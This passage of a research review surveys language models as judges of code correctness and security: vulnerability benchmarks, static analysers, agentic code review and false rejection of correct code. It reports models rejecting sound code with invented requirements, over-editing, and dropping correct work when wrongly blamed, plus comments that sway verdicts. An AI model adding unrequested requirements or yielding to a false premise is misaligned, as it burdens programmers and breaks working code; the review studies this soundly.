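| `/safedir/link`, a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd` | opens | refuses |

A test suite with the first three rows would pass. CriticGPT's comment mentioned both of the remaining problems, similarly named directories and symbolic links (entries that point to a file somewhere else). It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which returns the deepest directory that two paths share. For `/safedir_old/keys.txt` and `/safedir` the result is `/`, so the file is outside. However, `commonpath` looks only at names and doesn't follow links. A sound repair also needs `realpath`, which does:

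```python
def open_safe(path):
    root = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([root, full]) != root:
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

Even this version assumes that an attacker can't swap a file for a link between the check and the call to `open`.

A judge could reject the first function by taking its specification literally. Most security benchmarks don't supply a specification. The judge sees some code and has to say whether it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. It has to know already the rule that a flaw would break, as with the reserve-fuel rule in Zietsman's experiment.

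Studies of "vulnerability detection" also cover three different tasks: classifying a single function as vulnerable or safe, reviewing a proposed change, and searching a whole codebase with tools. Models do much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### Classifying one function

Early results were poor. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on 228 code scenarios. The models' answers changed from run to run, and their reasoning was often wrong or didn't match their verdicts.

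Since then, the usual test has been a pair of functions from a real security fix, one from before the fix and one from after. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built the best-known collection, PrimeVul, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Older datasets had labeled every function that a fix touched as vulnerable, although a fix often changes other code too. When researchers checked samples by hand, only 24% to 60% of the functions labeled vulnerable in most of these datasets actually were. PrimeVul keeps a function only if the fix changed nothing else, or if the public description of the flaw points to it. These two rules were right for 86% and 92% of the samples checked. PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs in C and C++, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text.

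A judge can respond to a pair in four ways. Let $C$ be the share of pairs on which it gets both versions right, $V$ the share on which it calls both vulnerable, $S$ the share on which it calls both safe, and $R$ the share on which it gets both wrong. Then

$$\text{false acceptance} = S + R, \qquad \text{false rejection} = V + R,$$

$$\text{detection} - \text{false rejection} = (C + V) - (V + R) = C - R.$$

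When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got both versions right in 12.9% of PrimeVul pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing. That is slightly too harsh, because guessing also got both versions wrong in 24.7% of pairs, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4. Subtracting the percentage of pairs with both wrong from the percentage with both right gives 4.6 points for GPT-4 and about -2 for guessing.

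Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, repeated the test with much newer models. They used PrimeVul, four other released benchmarks (including the one by Ullah and colleagues) and a pooled set of 5,705 pairs, partly drawn from PrimeVul. Each model saw one function at a time and gave a verdict followed by a short reason. The researchers asked three times and took the majority answer. The table shows rates derived from their results on 1,000 pooled pairs, with GPT-4's PrimeVul result for comparison.

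| Judge | Vulnerable functions accepted | Repaired functions rejected | Difference between detection and false rejection, in points | Same answer to both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024, PrimeVul) | 32.8% | 62.6% | 4.6 | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21.6% | 56.7% | 21.7 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.0% | 55.2% | 15.8 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.9% | 55.5% | 9.5 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 | 87.0% |
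| Qwen3-Coder | 48.7% | 44.5% | 6.8 | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.4% | 73.0% | 2.6 | 86.2% |

GPT-5.2 missed only 7% of the flaws because it called nearly everything vulnerable. Its F1 score of 0.672 was the highest of the seven commercial and large open models on these pairs, but a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 0.667. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore argue that studies shouldn't report F1 on its own.

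They also tested 61 smaller open models. Of all 68 models, 37 had a difference too close to zero to distinguish from chance. But 64 of the 68 gave the two versions of a function the same verdict more often than they would have if each answer had been independent. The verdict mostly depended on the code the two versions share, and the repair seldom changed the verdict.

These differences are far smaller than the 93 to 95 points that Farrag's judges reached on inserted bugs in short Python functions. Farrag's judges were newer, which may account for some of the gap. But this task is also harder, and may sometimes be impossible, because whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere, such as whether its caller has already checked the input. Ding and colleagues doubt that even a person could always decide from the function alone. Some of the labels are probably wrong too. Nobody has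 measured how well people do on these pairs.

Like Ribeiro and colleagues, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked in the models' hidden states for information that the verdicts don't reflect. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those states and compared its vulnerability scores for the two versions in each pair. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probe picked the vulnerable version 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 57% for the verdicts of six models. But on pairs where the repair had removed code, the probe was close to chance. It had probably learned to detect the kind of code that repairs add rather than the flaw itself.

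Two results are much better than the rest. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called both vulnerable in 72.4%. The GPT-4.1 figure needs to be replicated because it is hard to reconcile with other studies, where the best untrained model gets about 22% on any released set. The other result, which Cichoń and Dmitruk cite, is 64% on PrimeVul pairs, from a group of agents that first wrote down how the code should behave. These benchmarks leave out roughly that specification, which may explain a good part of the judges' difficulty.

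False rejections are also common in benchmarks without this pairing. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), frontier models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of safe functions.

### Comparison with static analysers

Programmers had automatic security checks long before language models. Static analysers, such as CodeQL and Semgrep, check source code against fixed rules without running it.

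*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) compared such tools with language models on 250 C programs, written by security experts and averaging 42 lines. For each of 25 known types of weakness, six programs contain the flaw and four don't. The table shows selected results, including those for ESBMC, a formal verifier that searches mathematically for an input that triggers an error.

| Tool | Flaws missed | Clean programs flagged | False alarms in total |
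|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 59% | 166 |
| o3-mini | 22% | 40% | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 55% | 116 |
| ESBMC | 65% | 9% | 32 |
| CodeQL | 71% | 21% | 49 |
| Semgrep | 77% | 27% | 70 |
| Clang Analyzer | 91% | 1% | 2 |

The language models found far more flaws than the static analysers, but they also flagged about half of the clean programs. Semgrep's false-alarm rate was higher than its detection rate. This comparison is slightly unfair to every tool, because a detection had to name the right flaw, while any alarm counted against a clean program. The models' advantage may shrink on longer code. When the researchers joined several clean programs into one of more than 400 lines and hid a single flaw in it, most models missed the flaw and reported others that weren't there.

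Relying on static analysers to decide which programs count as secure, as researchers often do, looks risky. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 programs written by language models and judged 61% of them secure. CodeQL's verdicts matched these human labels 61% of the time and Semgrep's 65%, compared with 61% if every program were simply labelled secure.

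On whole projects, language models again find more flaws than static analysers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, compared four static analysers, five specialized tools built on language models and two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The general agents found the largest share of 265 known vulnerabilities. In a much smaller comparison, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a language model found three of the known flaws in four WordPress plugins, while Semgrep, with its free rules, found none.

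False alarms remain a serious problem for both kinds of tool. Li and colleagues sampled 6,442 warnings about 24 active projects, and 5,896 of them (92%) were false. Codex did most of the labeling, and people checked samples. The false-alarm rate varied a lot between tools, and the lowest was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java.

### Reviewing a change

A reviewer of a proposed change has more information than a judge of a single function. The diff shows where to look, and the reviewer can usually read the rest of the codebase.

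*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a benchmark built from 265 real changes that introduced a vulnerability into large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change is paired with a version that includes the later repair. To check most of the labels, the researchers ran an attack on three versions of the code and required it to succeed only on the one with the flaw. People settled 48 cases that automatic checks couldn't.

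The agents received the diff, the commit message and the codebase, with no hint that anything was wrong. To get credit, an agent had to explain the actual cause of the flaw. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded the explanations. The second column of figures shows how often each agent reported any problem.

| Model | Flaw correctly explained | Any problem reported | Number of findings after the repair |
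|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 98.1% | 4% fewer |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 94.7% | 14% fewer |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 99.6% | 6% fewer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 97.7% | 13% fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 97.0% | 6% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 84.5% | 31% fewer |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 84.2% | 28% fewer |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 80.0% | 11% more |

Most of these agents would have looked nearly perfect under a yes-or-no score. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but blamed the wrong mechanism. In one change to the download tool curl, for example, a request kept a pointer to memory that the program later freed. All eight agents commented on the right file, but several described a memory leak or a logic error instead, and fixing the reported leak would have left the vulnerability in place.

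The agents could tell the two versions apart to some extent. When an agent's only finding on the original change was the real flaw, it reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when its only finding was wrong. But most agents reported nearly as many problems after the repair as before it. Some of the problems reported after the repair may be real flaws that nobody has recorded, so SecPRBench can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate.

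Adding a security-focused harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, doesn't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported no flaws. Anthropic's equivalent raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it finished, at about ten times the cost.

### Searching a whole codebase

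The most striking results of 2026 come from agents that search large codebases and try out attacks. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this work and found that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and repair real vulnerabilities without human help. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April, is the best-known case. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen benchmarks,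 which mostly measure exploit building.

Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. On curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model has improved more clearly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

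Results like these don't show how accurately a model classifies a function or reviews a change. Suppose a codebase has 100 flaws, and an agent reports 20 of them and nothing else. Every report is correct, but a reviewer with the same detection rate would miss the other 80. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, so Lbath and colleagues rate agents by the share of their reports that turn out to be correct. A searching agent also never has to declare code safe, and it can avoid many false alarms by dropping any suspicion it can't turn into a working exploit. A judge that only reads one function can't test its suspicions this way, and it must say whether the code is flawed or safe.

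In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested the same models on two tasks, using confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb's own code. The models reviewed the pull request that had introduced a flaw in one task and searched the codebase as it stood just before the fix in the other.

| Model | Flaws found in review (40 cases) | Flaws found in search (49 cases) |
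|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Sonnet found more than twice as large a share of the flaws in the search as in the review. In one review, it read code that skipped an authorization check and described the omission as an unconventional way of writing the program. GPT-5.5 read the same code and worked out that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation. In 12 of the 40 reviews, Opus opened no files and reported nothing, usually because the change was small and seemed harmless.

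The instructions probably account for part of the gap. The review prompt told the models to stay silent about doubtful problems, while the search prompt listed files to audit and included worked examples of flaws. Neither set of figures includes false rejections, because Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri didn't assume a finding was wrong if it matched no known vulnerability. When Sonnet missed the known flaw in a search, it reported five other problems on average, and some may have been real.

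## How often is correct code rejected, and on what grounds?

The judges that Jin and Chen tested rejected roughly half of the programs labeled correct. In Farrag's replication, newer judges rejected 4% to 6%, after Farrag removed programs that were labeled correct but turned out to be defective. Most of the drop came with the newer models. In both studies, judges on average rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict.

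### From 60.7% to 5.9%

The table shows the average false rejection rate as the models and the labels changed. The ratio compares the longest prompt with the verdict-only prompt.

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation, fix | Ratio | Changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 1.4 | |
| Six newer models, released labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 1.4 | Models, sampling settings, system prompt |
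| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.5 | Failing and duplicate programs removed, Java added, method of averaging |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.6 | Programs with known defects removed |

The largest fall came with the newer models, though different settings may account for some of it. The original study set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, while Farrag left it at each provider's default. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at high effort and the others mostly at their default reasoning settings, so at least some of the newer judges probably worked through the code before answering. The versions of two older models are also uncertain, because the original paper and its code list different ones.

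Wrong labels can't explain the older judges' results. Suppose 18.6% of the programs labeled correct were defective, as in Farrag's audited set, and the older judges rejected every one of them. With the longest prompt, they would still have rejected this share of the sound programs:

$$\frac{60.7 - 18.6}{100 - 18.6} \approx 52\%$$

The share of defective programs in the original set may be different, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

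The audit changed several things at once, and they didn't all move the rate in the same direction. Adding Java raised it, because the judges rejected 21.5% of the Java programs when given the longest prompt. On Python alone, with the three collections weighted equally, the rate fell from 20.3% to 14.1%. Most of that drop came from MBPP, where the rate fell from 28.9% to 18.0%. The audit removed eight faulty MBPP programs, which appear 46 times in the released pairs, and counted each remaining program once instead of about six times. Farrag didn't measure the effects of these two changes separately.

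The adjudicated labels exclude the 79 defective programs. Adding back the ones that fail only at a numeric limit gives rates of 5.0% and 8.7%.

The longest prompt raised the false rejection rate by 18.8 percentage points in the original study and by only 2.2 with adjudicated labels, but the increase relative to the verdict-only rate was nearly the same. Even the smaller increase matters when most code is sound. If 10 of every 100 programs were buggy, a judge with the adjudicated rates would catch 9.9 of them with either prompt. It would also reject 3.3 sound programs with the verdict-only prompt and 5.3 with the longest one, so about a quarter of its rejections would be wrong with the former and about a third with the latter.

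### The reasons judges gave

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections into twelve categories, assigning each rejection one main reason. Four of the categories cover 87.2% of the rejections. The four functions below are correct, invented examples.

```python
def is_palindrome(s):
    """Return True if s reads the same forwards and backwards."""
    return all(s[i] == s[-1 - i] for i in range(len(s) // 2))

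def above(numbers, limit):
    """Return the numbers that are greater than limit."""
    return [x for x in numbers if x > limit]

def sum_to(n):
    """Return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, including n."""
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))

def has_negative(numbers):
    """Return True if at least one of the numbers is negative."""
    return any(x < 0 for x in numbers)
```

| Reason | Share | A mistaken objection | Why it is mistaken |
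|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed logic error | 48.2% | `is_palindrome` checks only half of the string | Each comparison covers one character from each half |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | `above` doesn't sort its result | The specification doesn't ask for sorting |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | `sum_to` goes one number too far | Python's `range` stops just before its second value |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | `has_negative` returns True for 3 and -1, although 3 is positive | One negative number is enough |

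All five judges rejected correct code most often for a claimed logic error. This category covers any claim that the algorithm is wrong or that a step is missing, and the judges often gave no input that would show the failure. Objections to style, speed or rounding were rare, so the judges weren't mainly enforcing good coding habits. Jin and Chen suggest making a judge cite the exact part of the requirement that the code violates and give an input on which it fails. That rule would make it hard to raise an objection like the one to `is_palindrome`, because no such input exists.

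Some explanations contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o both to review programs and to check reviews for contradictions, and it flagged 61 in its own reviews. In 93% of these, it had rejected the program and then described the code as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly did the opposite, accepting the program and then describing a fault in 88% of its 147 contradictions.

The percentages for each reason are less reliable than they would be if all 4,190 cases were independent. Judging by the published rejection rates, roughly three quarters of the cases come from MBPP, which contains repeated programs. If all five judges rejected one of these programs under both prompts that asked for explanations, that program would account for about 60 of the cases.

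### Rejections that were justified

Jin and Chen assumed that every canonical program was correct, so they counted every objection to one as mistaken. Some objections were probably right. For example, if a judge noticed the off-by-one error in the MBPP factorial program, Jin and Chen would have counted this as a false claim of a boundary error. Neither study checked how many of the 4,190 objections were justified.

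Farrag did check the newer judges' rejections. Of the 135 audited programs that were labeled correct but rejected by at least one judge with the longest prompt, 77 were defective, 29 had requirements that left the right behavior unclear, and 23 had no defect that Farrag found. The other six kept their classification from earlier checks. The adjudicated rates still count the ambiguous programs as correct, so some of the remaining false rejections are debatable.

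The judges' proposed fixes also exposed faults in the benchmark. In 64 reviews of Python programs, the fix and the canonical program gave different outputs for an input that the requirement allows. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of these cases and the canonical program in two.

These defects also make a low rejection rate harder to interpret. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected only 3.8% of the audited, supposedly correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Opus therefore rejected 16 of the 424 programs. Since 79 were defective, it must have accepted at least 63 defective programs. A reasonable reviewer might ignore the more obscure defects, but part of Opus's apparent advantage could come from overlooking defects.

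### Why asking for a fix might matter

The next table lists each judge's false rejection rate. The rates are based on the released labels for the older judges and the audited labels for the newer ones, so comparisons are fair only within each group.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation | Verdict, explanation, fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older, released labels** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
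| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |
| **Newer, audited labels** | | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
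| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |

All eleven judges rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The explanation and the fix had less consistent effects separately. Asking for an explanation lowered false rejection for Gemini and Mistral, and also asking for a fix lowered it for Llama. Some of this variation may be noise, since Jin and Chen report two false rejection rates for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval with the longest prompt, 36.0% in their main results and 46.0% as the starting point of a later experiment.

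The newer judges rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, and chance doesn't explain the overall effect. Farrag compared 2,537 pairs of verdicts, each pair from the same judge on the same correct program, with and without that request. With the request, 158 verdicts changed from accept to reject and 22 changed the other way.

The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the fix, so writing the fix can't have changed the verdict. The effect must come from the request for a fix, which the judge reads before it answers. Jin and Chen (2025) proposed in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* that a model told to justify its answer and patch the code tends to assume that something needs patching. Farrag suggests a possible cause, which is that AI assistants tend to go along with the premise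 of a request.

A longer prompt might also change the standard the judge applies. Jin and Chen acknowledge that asking for explanations and fixes could encourage a model to look for departures from best practice, even when the requirement doesn't mention them. Neither study separates these possible causes. A useful comparison would be a prompt of the same length that asks for extra work but doesn't mention faults.

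Prompt wording can affect verdicts. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that every model tested found more vulnerabilities when the prompt stressed the danger of a security breach than when it stressed keeping the development pipeline moving.

The 2025 study also tested two prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One asked the judge to list what the specification requires and check the code against each item. The other asked it to describe the required behavior and the actual behavior, then compare them. Across three older models and three collections, the average false rejection rate was 34.3% with the verdict-only prompt, 29.3% with the checklist and 23.5% with the comparison.

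A likely reason for these improvements is that both new prompts put the analysis before the verdict, a change that also helped the weaker hardware judges in Mahmud's study. Leaving out the fix can't explain the improvements, because the verdict-only prompt had no fix step either. The 2025 tests included no buggy programs, though, so the new prompts may simply have made the judges more lenient.

When Mahmud showed models the correct and buggy versions of a hardware module side by side, most picked the correct one more reliably than they classified each version alone. This suggests that judges often detect differences that their separate verdicts don't reflect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in both orders for 98% of pairs. A judge that can rank two programs but rejects both may be applying too strict a standard. Side-by-side comparison isn't much use in ordinary review, where no correct version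 exists to compare with, and weaker models tended to favor whichever version came first.

### When someone applies an unneeded fix

A false rejection wastes some of a programmer's time if they check it. It can do more damage if a person or an automated system applies the proposed fix.

Farrag ran the fixes proposed in 406 rejections of audited correct programs. Of these fixes, 335 passed the task's tests, 50 failed them, and 21 didn't run. Those 21 changed a function's name or return type or imported a package that wasn't available. So 17.5% of the fixes left the program failing its tests or unable to run.

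Most of the 406 fixes were for programs that later proved defective, so those programs did need fixing. Of the 121 fixes for programs that still counted as correct, 35 (28.9%) failed or didn't run. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 14.1% to 43.7%, because these fixes cover only 57 programs. Of the 285 fixes for defective programs, 36 (12.6%) failed or didn't run, so excluding the defective programs raised the measured failure rate.

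Weak tests probably miss some of the damage. Before the defective programs were removed, 28.0% of the HumanEval fixes failed or didn't run, compared with 11.8% for MBPP, where some tasks have only three assertions. Even so, applying every fix automatically would break about 1.7% of the sound programs, because these judges rejected just 5.9% of them and the damage rate was 28.9%.

Older judges broke more working code. Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review the 164 canonical HumanEval programs and suggest corrected code where necessary. GPT-4o rejected 57.9% of the programs, and its suggestions broke 10.0% of all 164. Gemini rejected 33.3%, and its suggestions broke 12.4% of all 164. GPT-4o rejected more programs but broke fewer, so many of its changes must have been harmless.

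A reviewer can also rewrite code without giving a verdict. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 contest problems. A second model then read each draft, without running it, and returned either the unchanged draft or a revised program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
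|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |

Whether this kind of review helps depends partly on how good the drafts are. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that already work, $f$ the chance that the reviewer fixes a failing draft, and $h$ the chance that it breaks a working one. Then

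$$\text{change in pass rate} = (1-p)f - ph,$$

which is positive only if $p < f/(f+h)$. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, $f$ was 0.30 and $h$ about 0.12. At those rates, review would have helped only if fewer than about 71% of the drafts worked, and 91% of them did. The threshold is rough, since the estimate of $f$ rests on just ten failing drafts.

In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced the sorted list in a working solution with a different data structure, and the new version failed. Xiang and colleagues note that their prompt had no separate step for deciding whether to change anything. They suggest asking the reviewer to make that decision first and to keep the writer's structure when in doubt.

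AI agents can also damage their own correct work when a message wrongly blames it for a later problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in up to 60% of runs, depending on the model.

Even when a bug is real, a model may change far more code than it needs to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 Python functions and asked models to repair them. One function needed only one line changed, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and handling for missing values that no test required. These additions resemble the unstated requirements that judges cite when they reject correct code. Asking the models to keep as much of the original as possible reduced the average unnecessary change from 19.5% to 13.1% of the function's length and raised the share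 of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

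## Is correct code rejected more often when it is unconventional?

Judges probably do reject correct code more often when its structure or algorithm is unusual, but the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from tests in which a model compares two programs, and there seems to be no published test of how often judges reject a rare but correct algorithm. Odd variable names, by contrast, mostly made older judges more lenient.

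### Three kinds of unconventional code

Each of the four Python functions below returns True if a positive whole number is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and False otherwise.

```python
def usual(n):
    while n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    return n == 1

def renamed(qzv):
    while qzv % 2 == 0:
        qzv = qzv // 2
    return qzv == 1

def restructured(n):
    while True:
        if n % 2 != 0:
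            return n == 1
        n = n // 2

def different_algorithm(n):
    return n & (n - 1) == 0
```

The usual version halves the number until it is odd, then checks whether the result is 1. `renamed` differs only in a name, which is the same kind of difference as unusual comments or spacing. `restructured` does the same halving in the same order but exits the loop from within its body.

The last function uses `&` instead of repeated halving. This operator keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. In binary, 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111, so `8 & 7` is 0. If a number is not a power of two, combining it with the number one below it in this way leaves at least one 1. This function seems the most likely to draw a mistaken objection, because the same expression would be a bug in C, where `==` takes effect before `&`. Python applies `&` first, so the function is correct.

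### Names and comments

Moon and colleagues' Python results, described earlier, are part of a larger test that covered six superficial changes, eight judges, and 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages. The table shows how often four of the judges rejected correct Java programs.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
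| None | 13.5% | 17.3% | 38.3% | 45.2% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 8.2% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 20.1% |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | 13.0% | 18.0% | 37.0% | 47.5% |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 19.9% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 47.2% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 40.2% | 36.0% | 56.8% | 74.9% |
| Variables renamed with 24 random letters | 15.2% | 12.7% | 29.2% | 47.5% |
| Unused function added | 18.5% | 14.5% | 34.7% | 49.7% |

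Comments affected the judges' accuracy more than strange-looking code did. Across all judges and languages, comments describing the wrong task moved accuracy up or down by an average of 15.3 percentage points. The beginner comment changed it by 5.6 points, random names by 4.3 and an unused function by 3.1. The beginner comment made judges stricter in 95% of cases. On Java, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rejection rate by 9.5 points for correct programs but only 3.7 points for incorrect ones.

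Random names made judges more lenient in 80% of cases. Moon and colleagues varied the length of these names in Python programs judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Single random letters made the judge slightly stricter, but names of two or more random letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. They suggest that the judge may treat long names as a sign of sophistication, though a person would probably find such code harder to read.

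Adding enough clutter had a similar effect. With eight unused functions added, the same judge rejected 10.7% of correct Python programs, down from 20.3%, but accepted 53.4% of incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. The gap between its detection rate and its false rejection rate narrowed from 43 percentage points to 36.

Having Gemini write test cases first reduced these biases but didn't remove them. The six changes moved its verdicts on correct programs by an average of 4.2 points, down from 5.2, and on incorrect programs by 4.1 points, down from 8.4. But Gemini also rejected more of the unaltered correct programs, 36.2% instead of 20.3%, while its detection rate rose only from 63.5% to 69.7%.

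So unusual names are a poor explanation for false rejections, at least in these older judges. The study didn't cover layout.

### Equivalent rewrites

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), reports the best-known test of restructured code. They asked eight models to judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. A function counted as correct if it passed its test suite. GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge, but it still rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python functions. It also accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions and 35% of the incorrect Python functions.

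The researchers then asked whether the correct acceptances came from understanding the code or from luck. They took 332 passing functions that both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had accepted, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, and made two new versions of each. One was a mutant, chosen at random from those that a tool generated. The other was an equivalent rewrite, which they made by hand with the first suitable change from this list:

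| Rewrite | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, or the reverse | 59 | 3 |
| Two branches of a conditional swapped | 45 | 23 |
| Two independent statements swapped | 45 | 30 |
| True-or-false variable reversed throughout | 0 | 2 |
| Local variable renamed `var` | 42 | 23 |
| Statement added that has no effect | 45 | 15 |

A judge that understood the originals should reject every mutant and accept every rewrite.

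| Judge | Language | Mutants rejected | Rewrites rejected | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Java | at least 88% | 21% | at least 67 |
| GPT-4 | Python | 97% | 36% | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | Java | at least 88% | 46% | at least 42 |
| GPT-3.5 | Python | at least 88% | 54% | at least 34 |

GPT-3.5 scored almost as well as GPT-4 on mutants, but it also rejected about half of the correct rewrites, so many of its detections could have come from a general tendency to reject code. GPT-4's high score on Python mutants is also less impressive given its 36% false rejection rate. Both judges could still distinguish mutants from correct rewrites to a considerable extent.

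Crupi and colleagues didn't ask the judges about the unaltered originals a second time, so their experiment can't establish that rewriting a function makes GPT-4 reject it 21% or 36% of the time. Haroon and colleagues' test of misleading names lacks the same control.

Because this control is missing, rewriting could account for anything from none of the new rejections to all of them (21% in Java and 36% in Python). If GPT-4's verdicts on correct functions were perfectly stable, it would reject none of the originals on a second reading, and rewriting would explain every new rejection. If its verdicts were pure chance, with the same odds for every correct function, it would reject about 28% of the Java originals and 54% of the Python ones, which is more than it rejected of the rewrites. The truth is presumably somewhere in between.

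Crupi and colleagues don't report running the mutants against the tests, so some may be equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code. GPT-4 rejected about 93 of the 96 Python mutants. If ten of the 96 were equivalent, at least seven of those rejections would be mistakes that the study counted as successes.

The results also aren't broken down by type of rewrite. Renaming a variable and adding a useless statement, both mild changes, account for 125 of the 332 cases. A restructured loop may be much harder for a judge to follow, or it may make no difference.

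*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) applied up to seven changes in a row before asking models whether two programs were equivalent. It found the models brittle to such changes, but they were about the same age as GPT-4o.

### Do judges undervalue code written by people?

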